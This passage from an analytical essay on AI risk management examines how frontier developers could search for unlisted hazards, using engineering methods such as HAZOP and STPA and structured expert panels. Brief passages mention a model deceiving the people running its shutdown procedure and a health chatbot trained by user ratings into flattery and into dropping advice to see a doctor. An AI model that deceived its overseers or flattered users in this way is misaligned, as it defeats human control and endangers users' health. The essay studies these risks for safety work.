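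Stelling and colleagues concede that they may underrate a company that does good work but writes little about it. But they argue that their criteria cover practices companies ought to document, and that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. Companies may worry that detailed promises would expose them to legal liability. Stelling and colleagues answer that frameworks are supposed to make companies accountable, and that liability is part of accountability.

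This answer works fairly well for unknown risks. A company might have good reason not to disclose exactly how it tests a model's knowledge of pathogens, but it reveals almost nothing by writing that it will look for new risks before each release. Its lawyers might still dislike the promise, since a regulator could ask after an accident why the search had missed the cause. However, a company can promise to look for new risks without guaranteeing that it will find them.

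The scores can also make a company look better than it is. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. A company can earn marks for having thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model in time. This hardly matters yet for unknown risks, because the companies have made few promises that they could break or carry out badly. It would matter more if they began writing passages about unknown risks to satisfy the graders.

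SaferAI's finding that developers do poorly on unknown risks doesn't depend much on who does the marking. If every score for unknown risks were one step higher on the scale, so that 0% became 10% and 10% became 25%, Amazon would have 25%, G42 and NVIDIA about 21%, and everyone else 10%. Those scores would still be poor. The finding about exclusions depends more on the marker, because the same change would give OpenAI 75%, which is a good score.

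We can learn very little from the ranking on unknown risks. Amazon scored higher than Anthropic because of a passage about red teamers, but a different grader could easily have put Anthropic ahead for its promise about threat models. The scores are not evidence that either company is better than the other at finding new risks.

SaferAI's work on G42's framework raises a different worry, because a framework is likely to score well if the people marking it helped to write it. G42 came third overall with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. But its framework has no commitment to search for unknown risks, and it got 7% on that criterion, so if SaferAI favoured G42, it didn't do so there. The omission is also a little awkward for SaferAI, because this commitment is one of its main demands and G42 had accepted its help.

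The results are also becoming out of date. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which it has since replaced. Anthropic also published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues graded the older policy because it was more comprehensive. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. A 0% in SaferAI's table therefore applies to an earlier text, and any of these companies may since have added the missing commitment.

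## How do other industries search for hazards that are on no list?

A developer looking for unlisted hazards could use methods that already exist in other industries. Chemical engineers have held workshops for this purpose since the 1960s, and engineers in aviation, rail and car-making have their own methods. All of these methods work from a description of the system. In the studies that checked such workshops against real accidents, teams typically anticipated between half and two thirds of what went wrong. A general-purpose AI model is also harder to analyse than a chemical plant, because it was not designed for one particular job.

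### HAZOP

In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), the team asks how each part of a design could deviate from what the designers intended. The method comes from the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, where in 1963 three staff spent three days a week for four months on the design of a new phenol plant. They began by looking for alternatives to each part, then switched to asking how each part could deviate. *HAZOP failure* (Feltoe, 2013) calls HAZOP probably the most widely used technique for identifying hazards in the process industry.

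A leader runs the meetings and a scribe records them. The other members should have different knowledge of the plant: the engineer who designed the process, someone who will operate it, someone who will maintain it, and specialists in subjects such as instruments or chemistry.

The team divides the plant diagram into sections called nodes, such as a single pipe that carries acid from a tank to a reactor. The designer states what should happen at each node, including the flow rate, temperature and pressure. The leader then applies a fixed set of guide words to that statement.

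| Guide word | What it could mean for the pipe |
|---|---|
| No | No acid flows |
| More | The acid flows too fast, or is too hot |
| Less | The acid flows too slowly, or is too cold |
| As well as | Water flows in along with the acid |
| Part of | The acid arrives without an additive it should contain |
| Reverse | The contents of the reactor flow back into the tank |
| Other than | A different chemical arrives |

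For the guide word "reverse", the team asks what could push the reactor's contents back up the pipe, and someone suggests that the pump might stop while the reactor is under pressure. They work out the consequence, perhaps a violent reaction in the tank, and check which safeguards exist, such as a one-way valve. If the valve isn't enough, the leader assigns a named person to find something better. The scribe records the deviation, causes, consequences, safeguards and action in one row of a worksheet, and the team moves on to the next guide word.

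The guide words prompt the team to consider a deviation even if nobody has thought of the hazard first. An engineer who has never worried about acid flowing backward still has to spend a few minutes on it. But the team has to work out the causes and consequences itself, and it can easily miss a cause or underestimate a consequence. The guide word "other than" is so broad that a tired team may give it very little thought. Feltoe holds the leader mainly responsible for the quality of a HAZOP, though he adds that failings in the organisation can also spoil it.

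### STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for complex systems that depend on software. She argued that most accidents in such systems begin with the way the parts interact rather than with a broken part, and can happen even when every part works as designed. STPA therefore concentrates on control, meaning any instruction or limit that one part of a system imposes on another. The parts can be people, computers or organisations.

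In STPA, analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them. They call these states hazards, which is narrower than the usual meaning of a source of possible harm. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) gives an example from aviation, where the losses include deaths and one hazard is a plane leaving its runway.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and components give instructions to which others and what information comes back. For the plane's brakes, it would show the pilots, the automatic braking system, the hydraulics, the wheels and the sensors that report wheel speed.

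In the third step, the analysts take each instruction, which STPA calls a control action, and ask whether it could be unsafe in any of four ways:

- Nobody gives the instruction when the situation requires it.
- Someone gives it when it causes a hazard.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

In the aviation example, one unsafe control action is that the pilots don't brake by hand when the automatic brakes aren't slowing the plane enough during landing.

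Finally, the analysts look for reasons each unsafe action might occur. For example, even when nothing is broken, the wheel speed signals can momentarily drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working, which could give the braking controllers wrong information about what the plane is doing.

STPA takes longer to learn than HAZOP, and a full analysis produces long tables. But a small team can get useful results from it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and Google reported that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

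### Fishbone diagrams and what-if sessions

Fishbone diagrams, which Campos and colleagues suggest for sorting red-team findings, can also help a team look for causes before anything has gone wrong. The team asks "why?" within each category of cause until the answers stop being useful. Koessler and Schuett warn that the team will miss the causes in any category it leaves out, and that the diagram can't show causes that feed back into each other.

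The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a faster relative of HAZOP, and a session can take as little as two hours. A facilitator goes through a process step by step and asks what would happen if something went differently, using a list of prompts such as timing and amount. For instance, a facilitator at a clinic for patients on blood thinners asked what would happen if the staff did not obtain the patient list.

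### HAZOP and STPA on a health chatbot

Suppose a company is planning a chatbot that gives health advice and remembers what each user has told it. This example illustrates the two methods but does not test them, because its author already knew some of the answers, such as that chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear.

When a user asks a question, the app looks up stored facts about her and passes them to the model, which writes a reply. A filter checks the conversation for signs of an emergency. The app then saves any new facts. Users can rate each reply, and the company trains later versions of the model on the ratings.

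A HAZOP team might take the memory lookup as its first node. The lookup is intended to give the model the current facts about this user's health that are relevant to her question.

| Guide word | Deviation and possible harm |
|---|---|
| No | The model receives nothing. It doesn't know that the user takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and suggests ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding in combination with it. |
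| More | The model receives three years of notes. It keeps returning to an old worry about her heart and overlooks a new symptom. |
| Less | The model receives most of the relevant facts but not her penicillin allergy. |
| As well as | The user once asked about her son's asthma, and the model takes it for hers. |
| Part of | The model receives the name of a drug without the date on which she stopped taking it. |
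| Reverse | Information goes from the model into the memory. A guess that she has an ulcer becomes a stored fact, and later replies treat it as a diagnosis. |
| Other than | The model receives the records of a different user. |

The "Reverse" row is the most interesting. A designer thinking about a chatbot's memory would probably worry about forgetting and privacy, and might not notice that the chatbot can record its own guesses as medical history.

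An STPA team would begin by choosing a loss to prevent, such as death or serious injury, and then name a hazard that could lead to it, such as a seriously ill user going without treatment. In this example, the company controls the chatbot through training and instructions, the chatbot influences the user through advice, and the user decides what to do about her health. Her doctor also advises her but has no connection with the chatbot. The chatbot's only information about her symptoms comes from her, and the company learns about the chatbot mainly through ratings.

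One control action is the advice to see a doctor.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | Her symptoms get worse over six weeks, but each message looks mild by itself, so the chatbot never advises a visit. |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The chatbot suggests an appointment next week to someone who needs an ambulance. |
| Wrong time or order | The chatbot suggests a month of home remedies first. |
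| Stopped too soon | The chatbot drops the subject when she says she would rather not go. |

The team then asks why the chatbot might drop the subject. Users may give low ratings to replies that send them to a doctor. Those ratings arrive within seconds, whereas an untreated illness can take months to cause harm, and the company may never hear about it. Each round of training could make the chatbot a little less insistent while the company's figures improve, even with the memory, the filter and the rating system all working as designed.

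The HAZOP team's hazards are mostly about wrong information, and the STPA team's are about what the company, the chatbot and the user can and can't see. Part of this difference comes from what each team in the example chose to examine. A HAZOP team could have made the ratings a node and asked what would happen if the ratings carried more weight than intended, and an STPA team could have examined the saving of new facts as a control action.

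The two methods also start from different places, which matters more for an open-ended search. An STPA team has to name its losses first. If it doesn't think of emotional dependence as a loss, the later steps won't add it. A HAZOP team doesn't need a list of harms, because it can follow a deviation to whatever consequence it has, but it does need a deviation to start from. A chatbot that is warm and attentive and remembers everything is doing what its designers wanted, so the team could go through every guide word without noticing that a lonely user has stopped seeing her friends. The team would find the problem with the guide word "more" only if somebody had said how much use was intended.

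Nearly every entry in the two tables is a new route to a familiar harm, either bad medical advice or a loss of privacy. A company that wanted to find entirely new risk domains through such a workshop would have to invite people who could recognise an unfamiliar harm when a guide word led to one.

### How much the workshops miss

Nobody has a complete list of the hazards in any real system, so researchers compare the hazards a team found with actual accidents or with those another team found.

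Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of incidents from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. Evaluators then judged which contributing causes a team would have identified with HAZOP or one of three other methods. Across the four methods, they judged that a team would have identified 55% of the contributing causes. The figure was 66% for causes in the physical plant, 49% for human actions, and only 33% for management and information. No workshops took place, so these figures rest on the evaluators' opinions, which may well have been too generous because they already knew how each incident had happened.

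Two hospital studies examined real workshops that used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways each part or step of a system can fail and scores each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), two teams at English teaching hospitals analysed the use of two antibiotics. Staff had reported 22 incidents over the previous three years, and 13 of them (59%) were of types that the teams identified. Seven of the other nine involved doses that staff had failed to give, which was the most commonly reported kind of incident and had happened repeatedly in the teams' own hospitals. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a British radiotherapy centre that used FMEA anticipated 25 of 38 incidents (about 66%).

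Shebl and colleagues also criticise the way FMEA teams rank failures. Teams score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores to get a priority number. A failure with a severity of 3 and a likelihood of 8 gets the same priority as one with a severity of 8 and a likelihood of 3, if both are equally hard to detect. The scores only put failures in order, so an 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4, and multiplying them makes little sense. An AI developer that sorted its red-team findings this way could rank a rare catastrophe below a common nuisance.

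For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues recruited ten people connected with a London service for patients taking warfarin and split them into two teams of five with matching professions. One team had a two-hour SWIFT session and the other spent six hours on a version of FMEA for healthcare. The same facilitators ran both sessions on the same day, from the same diagram of the clinic's work. The SWIFT team found 61 risks and the FMEA team found 72, but each team missed more than half of what the other found. The FMEA team gave its highest risk rating to twelve hazards that it wanted to investigate further. None of the twelve had a full match on the SWIFT team's list, and seven, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all.

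The overlap between the lists allows a rough estimate of what both teams missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Counting a partial match as half, the FMEA team found 37% of the risks on the SWIFT team's list. If it found the same share of all the risks in the service, then its 72 risks are 37% of the total:

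72 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 195

Potts and colleagues used a slightly different formula and estimated a total of 190 risks. Together, the two lists contain about 110 different risks, so about 80 would be on neither.

The true number is probably higher. The formula assumes that every risk is equally easy to find, but both teams surely found the obvious ones and missed some of the same subtle ones. It also leaves out risks outside the diagram. Earlier investigations of the same service had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between the clinic and other health services, such as their family doctors. The diagram covered only the clinic's own work, and these risks were largely absent from both lists. The FMEA team discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the topic aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise. Neither team mentioned needle safety, although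 the clinic takes blood samples.

An AI developer could use the same calculation to judge whether it had searched enough, a question SaferAI's criteria leave open. If two teams searched separately and their lists overlapped little, that would be a clear sign that the developer should keep looking. A large overlap would be weaker evidence that the search was complete, because people with similar training may miss the same hazards. Someone also has to decide which findings match, and the two researchers who did this in London agreed only moderately at first.

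It is unclear whether STPA teams do better. *A system safety approach for tomographic* (2019) reports that STPA produced more causal scenarios than FMEA for a radiotherapy machine. In a 2014 review for the Finnish research centre VTT, Teikari writes that in some systems STPA has revealed faults that older methods missed. But when Sulaman and his co-authors compared FMEA and STPA on the same collision avoidance system for cars, the results were similar. Koessler and Schuett suggest that STPA may reveal different causes, not just more of them. A longer list is weak evidence that a method is better, since the extra entries could be trivial.

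If different methods find different hazards, it makes sense to use more than one, as Potts and colleagues recommend. Hospitals mostly use only one. Of the 62 studies covered by *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used a single method and 12 used two.

### Attempts to use the methods on AI

Koessler and Schuett wrote their review for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They collected more than 100 techniques from an international standard on risk assessment and from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They selected ten that they thought could help with catastrophic risks from AI. Three of these, scenario analysis, fishbone diagrams and taxonomies, are for identifying risks.

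Koessler and Schuett did not select HAZOP or SWIFT. They class HAZOP as a traditional technique for hardware and think it may be too simple for AI, where many events interact. They prefer fishbone diagrams to both methods because a fishbone diagram gives the team more freedom than a fixed set of guide words.

For an open-ended search, this preference seems mistaken. A team can't draw a fishbone diagram until it has an undesired event to put at the head, so it has to know the risk already. The guide words restrict the team usefully, by making it consider questions it would not have chosen. Koessler and Schuett concede that fishbone diagrams sometimes only organise what people already know. Their objection about interacting events is stronger, but they admit that it also applies to fishbone diagrams.

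They included STPA but gave it their mildest endorsement, advising companies to start with a simpler diagram of causes, safeguards and consequences and to save STPA for complex issues. They expect it to be most useful for keeping a dangerous model under control. Before a training run, for example, a company could ask how its shutdown procedure might fail, including because the model deceives the people in charge of it.

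Mylius is more enthusiastic. He points out that developers' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but describe no systematic way to identify hazards. Without one, he argues, a company can't be very sure that it has missed no significant risk. This is true, but the hospital studies suggest that even a systematic method wouldn't justify that confidence. Mylius also tried STPA on a published plan for supervising an AI agent inside an AI company, but he took his hazards from an existing threat model, so he was searching only for new routes to known hazards.

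Other researchers have used language models to help with the work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to a system built on machine learning, with a six-part checklist in place of the usual four types of unsafe action. The paper reports that language models were effective at going through the checklist systematically, and it leaves decisions about the results to people. This could make STPA much less laborious, because most of the effort goes into filling in long tables. But a language model trained on what people have already written about AI risk may well tend to repeat familiar hazards.

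Using a language model to carry out hazard analysis could also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that works this way. The problems it lists include an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed while errors remain unresolved, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. All of these arise from the software around the model rather than the model itself.

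### Can anyone describe a general-purpose model?

A HAZOP team can ask about "more flow" because a designer has decided how much flow there should be, but nobody has decided how much chemistry a language model should know. A developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text and then finds out what it can do, and people use it for purposes the developer never considered. The model also has no equivalent of pipes and valves that a team could go through one at a time.

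*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), which lists the unsolved problems at each stage of risk management, makes much the same point. It argues that engineers developed HAZOP and similar techniques for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour, and that frontier AI strains these techniques because it is complex, has no single purpose and contains parts that interact non-linearly. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, so it isn't wholly independent support for SaferAI's position.

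As Ziosi and colleagues note, developers write detailed specifications of how their models should behave, and a HAZOP team could apply guide words to these. Applying "more" to an instruction to be supportive would quickly lead the team to consider flattery. "Other than" might lead them to consider a model that supports a user's plan to stop taking her medication. But a specification doesn't establish how capable a model will turn out to be, so a team could study every sentence without learning that the model is unusually good at troubleshooting laboratory work on a pathogen.

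Mylius instead replies that even if nobody understands the inside of a model, a company can describe the system it runs in: the filters on what users type, the monitoring of what the model writes, the checks on users' identity, and the incident response procedure. Hazards can come from how these interact. For example, a filter and a monitor might each work well in tests, while the team behind each assumes that the other's tool will catch a certain kind of request.

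This reply is convincing for a product such as the health chatbot, which has a purpose, a design and a known group of users, but less so for a developer that sells access to its model to thousands of other companies. Each company builds its own system, with its own tools and users, and the developer may know little about any of them. Ziosi and colleagues write that there is no standard way to list the components such systems depend on or to settle who is responsible where they join, which creates blind spots there. The London clinic had the same problem on a much smaller scale, since its worst risks lay at the handovers missing from the diagram.

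Ziosi and colleagues distinguish two problems. The first is that companies concentrate on what a model can do and look less systematically at how they deploy it, which tools it can reach and how people behave around it. The paper classes this as a failure to apply existing knowledge. Developers could therefore start on it now, and workshops like the ones in this section are a reasonable way to do so. The second problem is unknown risks and complex interactions, which the paper classes as a challenge to traditional risk management itself because existing techniques capture them poorly. Records of past incidents don't solve this problem, because they can't include events that have never happened and many of the databases rely on voluntary reports, which favour events that attract publicity.

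Ziosi and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and others to adapt these methods to AI by replacing the parts of a design with aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what its surroundings allow it to do. A team would go through these aspects as a HAZOP team goes through nodes. This avoids the need for a design, but the search then depends on the list of aspects, which can easily look more complete than it is. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, an older study of a chemical plant, Taylor argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which remain uninvestigated. A chemical engineer can mark on a diagram the pipes that the team hasn't reached, but no such diagram exists for a general-purpose model.

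A developer could still learn something about unlisted risks by applying STPA to its own release process. The control action would be the decision to release a model, and the analysts would ask what information reaches the people who decide. If those people receive only test results for listed risks, the analysts would see that they would get no warning of an unlisted danger. The analysis would not identify the danger, so somebody would have to explore the model or ask people who might recognise the danger.

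## Can structured expert elicitation find new risks, or only rate known ones?

Experts can find new risks as well as rate known ones, but the formal methods for consulting them are mostly designed for rating. Structured expert elicitation means collecting and combining experts' judgements under fixed rules that limit bias and group pressure. Three studies since 2025 have used it to estimate risks from AI. In each, the researchers finalised the list of risks before the panel saw it, and no new risk domain was identified.

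### Ideas and estimates

A developer can ask a virologist for ideas about how a model could cause serious harm, or for an estimate of how likely it is that a novice with the model could grow a particular virus.

Averaging experts' answers helps when they are rating known risks, but not when they are looking for new ones. If nine experts put a probability at 10% and a tenth puts it at 60%, the developer can take the average, 15%, and the errors of individual experts will partly cancel out. But if nine experts name cyberattack as a danger and the tenth names something nobody has considered, only the tenth answer is useful, and a method that pulls the group toward agreement may lose it.

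### Delphi

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times without knowing who gave which answer. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the method to a 1963 paper by Dalkey and Helmer.

A facilitator sends every expert the same questionnaire, and each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The facilitator removes the names and sends everyone the spread of answers and the reasons. The experts can then change their answers, and the facilitator repeats the process for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Anonymity gives a junior researcher less reason to defer to a famous professor, and it lets the professor change position without embarrassment.

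This procedure does not require numbers. Experts could list possible harms in the first questionnaire and comment on each other's proposals in the second. But researchers often judge the outcome by how far the experts agree, which is a poor test of a search for new risks because a risk that only one person has thought of starts out with no agreement.

### IDEA

SaferAI uses IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a modified Delphi process, for its risk models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

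Each expert first studies the evidence alone, then gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. For example, an expert might put a criminal group's chance of writing working malware between 20% and 50%, with a best guess of 30%, and be 80% sure of that range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

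The experts then see one another's estimates and discuss them to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. They don't have to reach a consensus. Afterward each expert makes a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

The first two steps would suit a search for new risks quite well, because experts could write down possible harms before hearing anyone else's and then question each other about them. The third and fourth steps require a quantity that everyone can estimate, so the group must have named the risk by then.

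### Cooke's classical model

IDEA's organisers can give every expert the same weight, while Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, which are questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator wrote seed questions about past changes in food prices because the experts were to estimate future ones.

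The experts answer with ranges, and the organisers compute two scores. Calibration measures whether the ranges are right as often as they should be. If an expert gives ranges that she is 90% sure of, about nine in ten should contain the true answer. Information measures how narrow the ranges are, since an expert could otherwise do well by giving enormous ones. As *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) sets out, the weight is proportional to

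calibration × information

and falls to zero if calibration is below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the organisers score the combined panel as if it were one more expert and keep the value at which it does best on the seed questions.

In this invented example, three experts estimate the chance that a criminal group could use a certain AI model to write working malware, and the cut-off is 0.05.

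| Expert | Estimate | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police analyst | 30% | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 57% |
| Security consultant | 40% | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 43% |
| Malware researcher | 80% | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0% |

With equal weights, the panel's answer is

(30 + 40 + 80) ÷ 3 = 50%

With Cooke's weights, it is

0.57 × 30 + 0.43 × 40 ≈ 34%

The malware researcher gave narrow ranges that were usually wrong, so the model gives her estimate no weight, which is reasonable when the goal is an accurate estimate. But she may have said 80% because she knows of a technique that the other two have never seen, and anyone looking for new risks would want to hear about it. Her low calibration score means that she is too sure of her numbers, but it isn't evidence that the technique doesn't exist.

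### How accurate are weighted panels?

Cooke and Goossens compared three ways of combining experts' judgments in 45 studies: Cooke's weights, equal weights, and relying only on the best-scoring expert. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke's weights did best of the three in 27 studies and beat equal weights in 44.

The second result is less conclusive than it sounds, because Cooke and Goossens judged the winner by multiplying calibration and information scores, the same formula the model uses to set the weights. As the 2022 paper points out, this may have favoured Cooke's method automatically. The 45 studies are therefore good evidence that performance weights improve those two scores, and weaker evidence that they bring the panel's answers closer to the truth.

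The scores seem to measure expertise. In another experiment, Cooke and Goossens gave technical questions to teachers and students at a technical training institution, and the teachers scored significantly better on both calibration and information.

Weighting probably matters more when the experts on a panel vary more in reliability. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested this idea on panels of language models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but became fragile when unreliable ones were added. Human panels may behave differently, but much the same reasoning applies, because weighting makes little difference when every expert is good.

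None of this evidence shows whether experts can think of new hazards, because they only answered questions that the organisers had already written.

### Can anyone score a search for unknown risks?

To score an expert's calibration, the organisers need a question and its true answer. They have neither for a risk that nobody has described, because they can't ask how likely a model is to cause a harm they can't specify.

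The people running an elicitation could ask a broader question, such as how likely it is that within three years an AI model will cause a serious harm that is not on any developer's list of known risks. The forecasts could be checked once the three years had passed. They could also write seed questions about the past, such as what share of last year's serious AI incidents fell outside the lists. An expert who answered these well would have a good sense of how incomplete the lists are, but might still be unable to name any missing risk.

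In a small SaferAI test that a developer could adapt, Murray, Barrett and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after falsifying three of them and the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. The test had only one reviewer, and he was checking numbers in front of him, which is easier than noticing that something is missing. A developer could test for that by removing a known scenario from its list and seeing whether a panel adds it back. A panel that failed would clearly be no use for finding unknown risks, but passing wouldn't prove that a panel could find them, because its members might have read the same papers as the developer.

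Potts and colleagues compared the lists of two separate panels at the London clinic. This method doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, but it can't show whether either panel has found the worst risk.

### SaferAI's panels

SaferAI began by studying one step of one attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a cybercrime group was to create working malware for use against a large company, and told them that the chance was 25% without AI. The experts then estimated the chance for each of five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty, assuming that exercise was the hardest the group's AI model could solve.

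The researchers invited twenty people. Eleven accepted, and seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop. The experts had seven and a half minutes to study each exercise and make a first estimate, five minutes for discussion and two and a half minutes to revise. They estimated a 30–35% chance of success for the AI models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest exercises. The experts disagreed widely, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question.

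The second study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), built risk models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to estimate the numbers for one model, a ransomware attack on small businesses. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a workshop. The researchers write that a process like this takes weeks or months, so they used language models simulating experts to estimate the effect of AI in all nine risk models.

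The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. They also disagreed with each other less than the humans did. This smaller spread of opinion may be harmless in an estimate, but it suggests that simulated experts may be a poor substitute for a varied human panel in a search for new ideas.

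The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' judgement. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. Murray, Quarks and colleagues suggest that some experts may be systematically over- or underconfident. But an expert who is far from the group and very sure of herself could be overconfident or could know something the others don't, and the correlation can't distinguish the two.

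### Where the nine attacks came from

The part of SaferAI's work closest to risk identification took place before the panel met, when the researchers combined existing lists of attackers, targets and methods of attack. The lists in the methodology paper give 560 possible combinations. Combining lists works a little like the guide words in a HAZOP, because it makes people consider pairings they might not have thought of, such as an unskilled attacker and a well-defended target.

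They then cut the combinations down to nine, going back and forth with four cybersecurity experts. The published categories of attack often covered only one step, such as phishing, so the experts helped define complete attacks, including theft through faked business emails and sabotage of industrial equipment. But these are all familiar crimes, in a domain that most developers already had on their lists.

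The rules for choosing scenarios made a surprise unlikely. Murray, Quarks and colleagues preferred attacks that had been common in the past and removed those they considered unrealistic. The methodology paper also recommends including attacks that AI makes possible for the first time, but the cyber study's listed rules don't include this. The filters make sense for estimating the damage from cybercrime, since historical data provides a baseline. The discarded combinations would be more interesting to someone looking for new routes to harm.

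### A Delphi study of 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a much larger panel of 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of risk, covering AI risk as a whole, in three rounds from September to November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030. In the second and third rounds, they saw the distribution of everyone's ratings and anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings.

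The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments carry on as they are. AI with dangerous capabilities came highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. These figures may well be too high. The experts were not trained forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

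The ratings help judge whether developers leave out known risks. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from the concentration of power in a few hands at 18%, but none of the twelve lists in METR's comparison includes that risk. A developer that excludes it could at least be asked to explain why.

The study describes no round in which experts could propose a 25th risk. The 24 categories come from the AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Saeri and colleagues chose it because they wanted categories that covered everything without overlapping, and because they worried that a finer list would exhaust the experts. Those are good reasons for a study that compares risks, but a list compiled from publications can't include a risk that nobody has published, and the 24 categories fit most, but not all, of the 1,725 risks.

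Some experts' comments did point to gaps. One asked for a separate category for people affected by a decision made with AI, such as someone refused a loan. This was a new kind of victim rather than a new risk, and the study's category of "affected stakeholders" arguably covered it. Possible harm to AI systems themselves was one of the 24 risks, but the scale covered only harm to people, their institutions, property and the environment. Experts struggled to rate this risk, and Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts.

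### Asking experts to propose risks

A horizon scan, an organised look for early signs of developments that could become important, is closer to an open-ended search. In a common format, each participant submits several possible issues in writing, and the group scores them for novelty and importance, discusses them, and scores them again. Researchers have also used Delphi-style methods to identify hazards in other fields. For example, *Scalable Delphi* cites a 2025 study that used AI to help identify risks in nuclear reactors.

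A developer could run this kind of scan on a description of a planned model. Most objections to expert panels would still apply, though some are weaker when panels propose risks than when they rate them.

Fifty estimates with ranges and reasons are a lot to ask of a busy specialist. Writing a list of possible harms might take each expert a day, so ten experts would need ten working days in total, plus time for a discussion. The developer could then request numerical estimates only for the few proposals that look serious.

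Participants in a workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that meaningful estimates require experts who understand both AI and the field in which the harm would occur, and that such people are very rare. Proposing a risk seems less demanding. A fraud investigator can explain what limits the number of victims a gang can deceive, and an engineer at the AI company can say whether the model would remove that limit, without either needing to know the other's field.

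The results depend heavily on who the experts are and what they are asked. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the specialists' ratings placed overreliance on AI 20th out of 24 for severity. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, overreliance came eighth. A developer can't know in advance whose expertise it will need, so it could give half the places to people nominated by outside organisations. That would at least stop it from choosing only people who share its assumptions.

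A varied panel helps only if the members don't influence each other too early. If the first speaker at a meeting mentions bioweapons, the group may well spend the next hour on them. IDEA already has experts work alone before they talk, and a developer could apply the same rule when it asks experts to propose risks. It should also keep the discussion groups small. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues split their experts into two groups because, they write, groups of more than five tend not to use everyone's opinion. These steps won't reveal a danger that nobody on the panel can see, however varied the panel is.

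The organisers can also lose an unusual idea after an expert has proposed it. Saeri and colleagues published a selection of comments on each risk, and one of their criteria was that a comment should reflect a pattern seen across several experts. That is sensible for summarising 272 people's opinions, but it filters out an idea that only one of them had. In a search for new risks, a proposal should stay on the list until somebody gives a reason for removing it, and the developer should publish that reason along with any objection from the proposer. Outsiders could then see which risks the panel raised and the company rejected, an explanation that SaferAI finds missing from most frameworks.

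## Has open-ended testing found risks that the lists missed?

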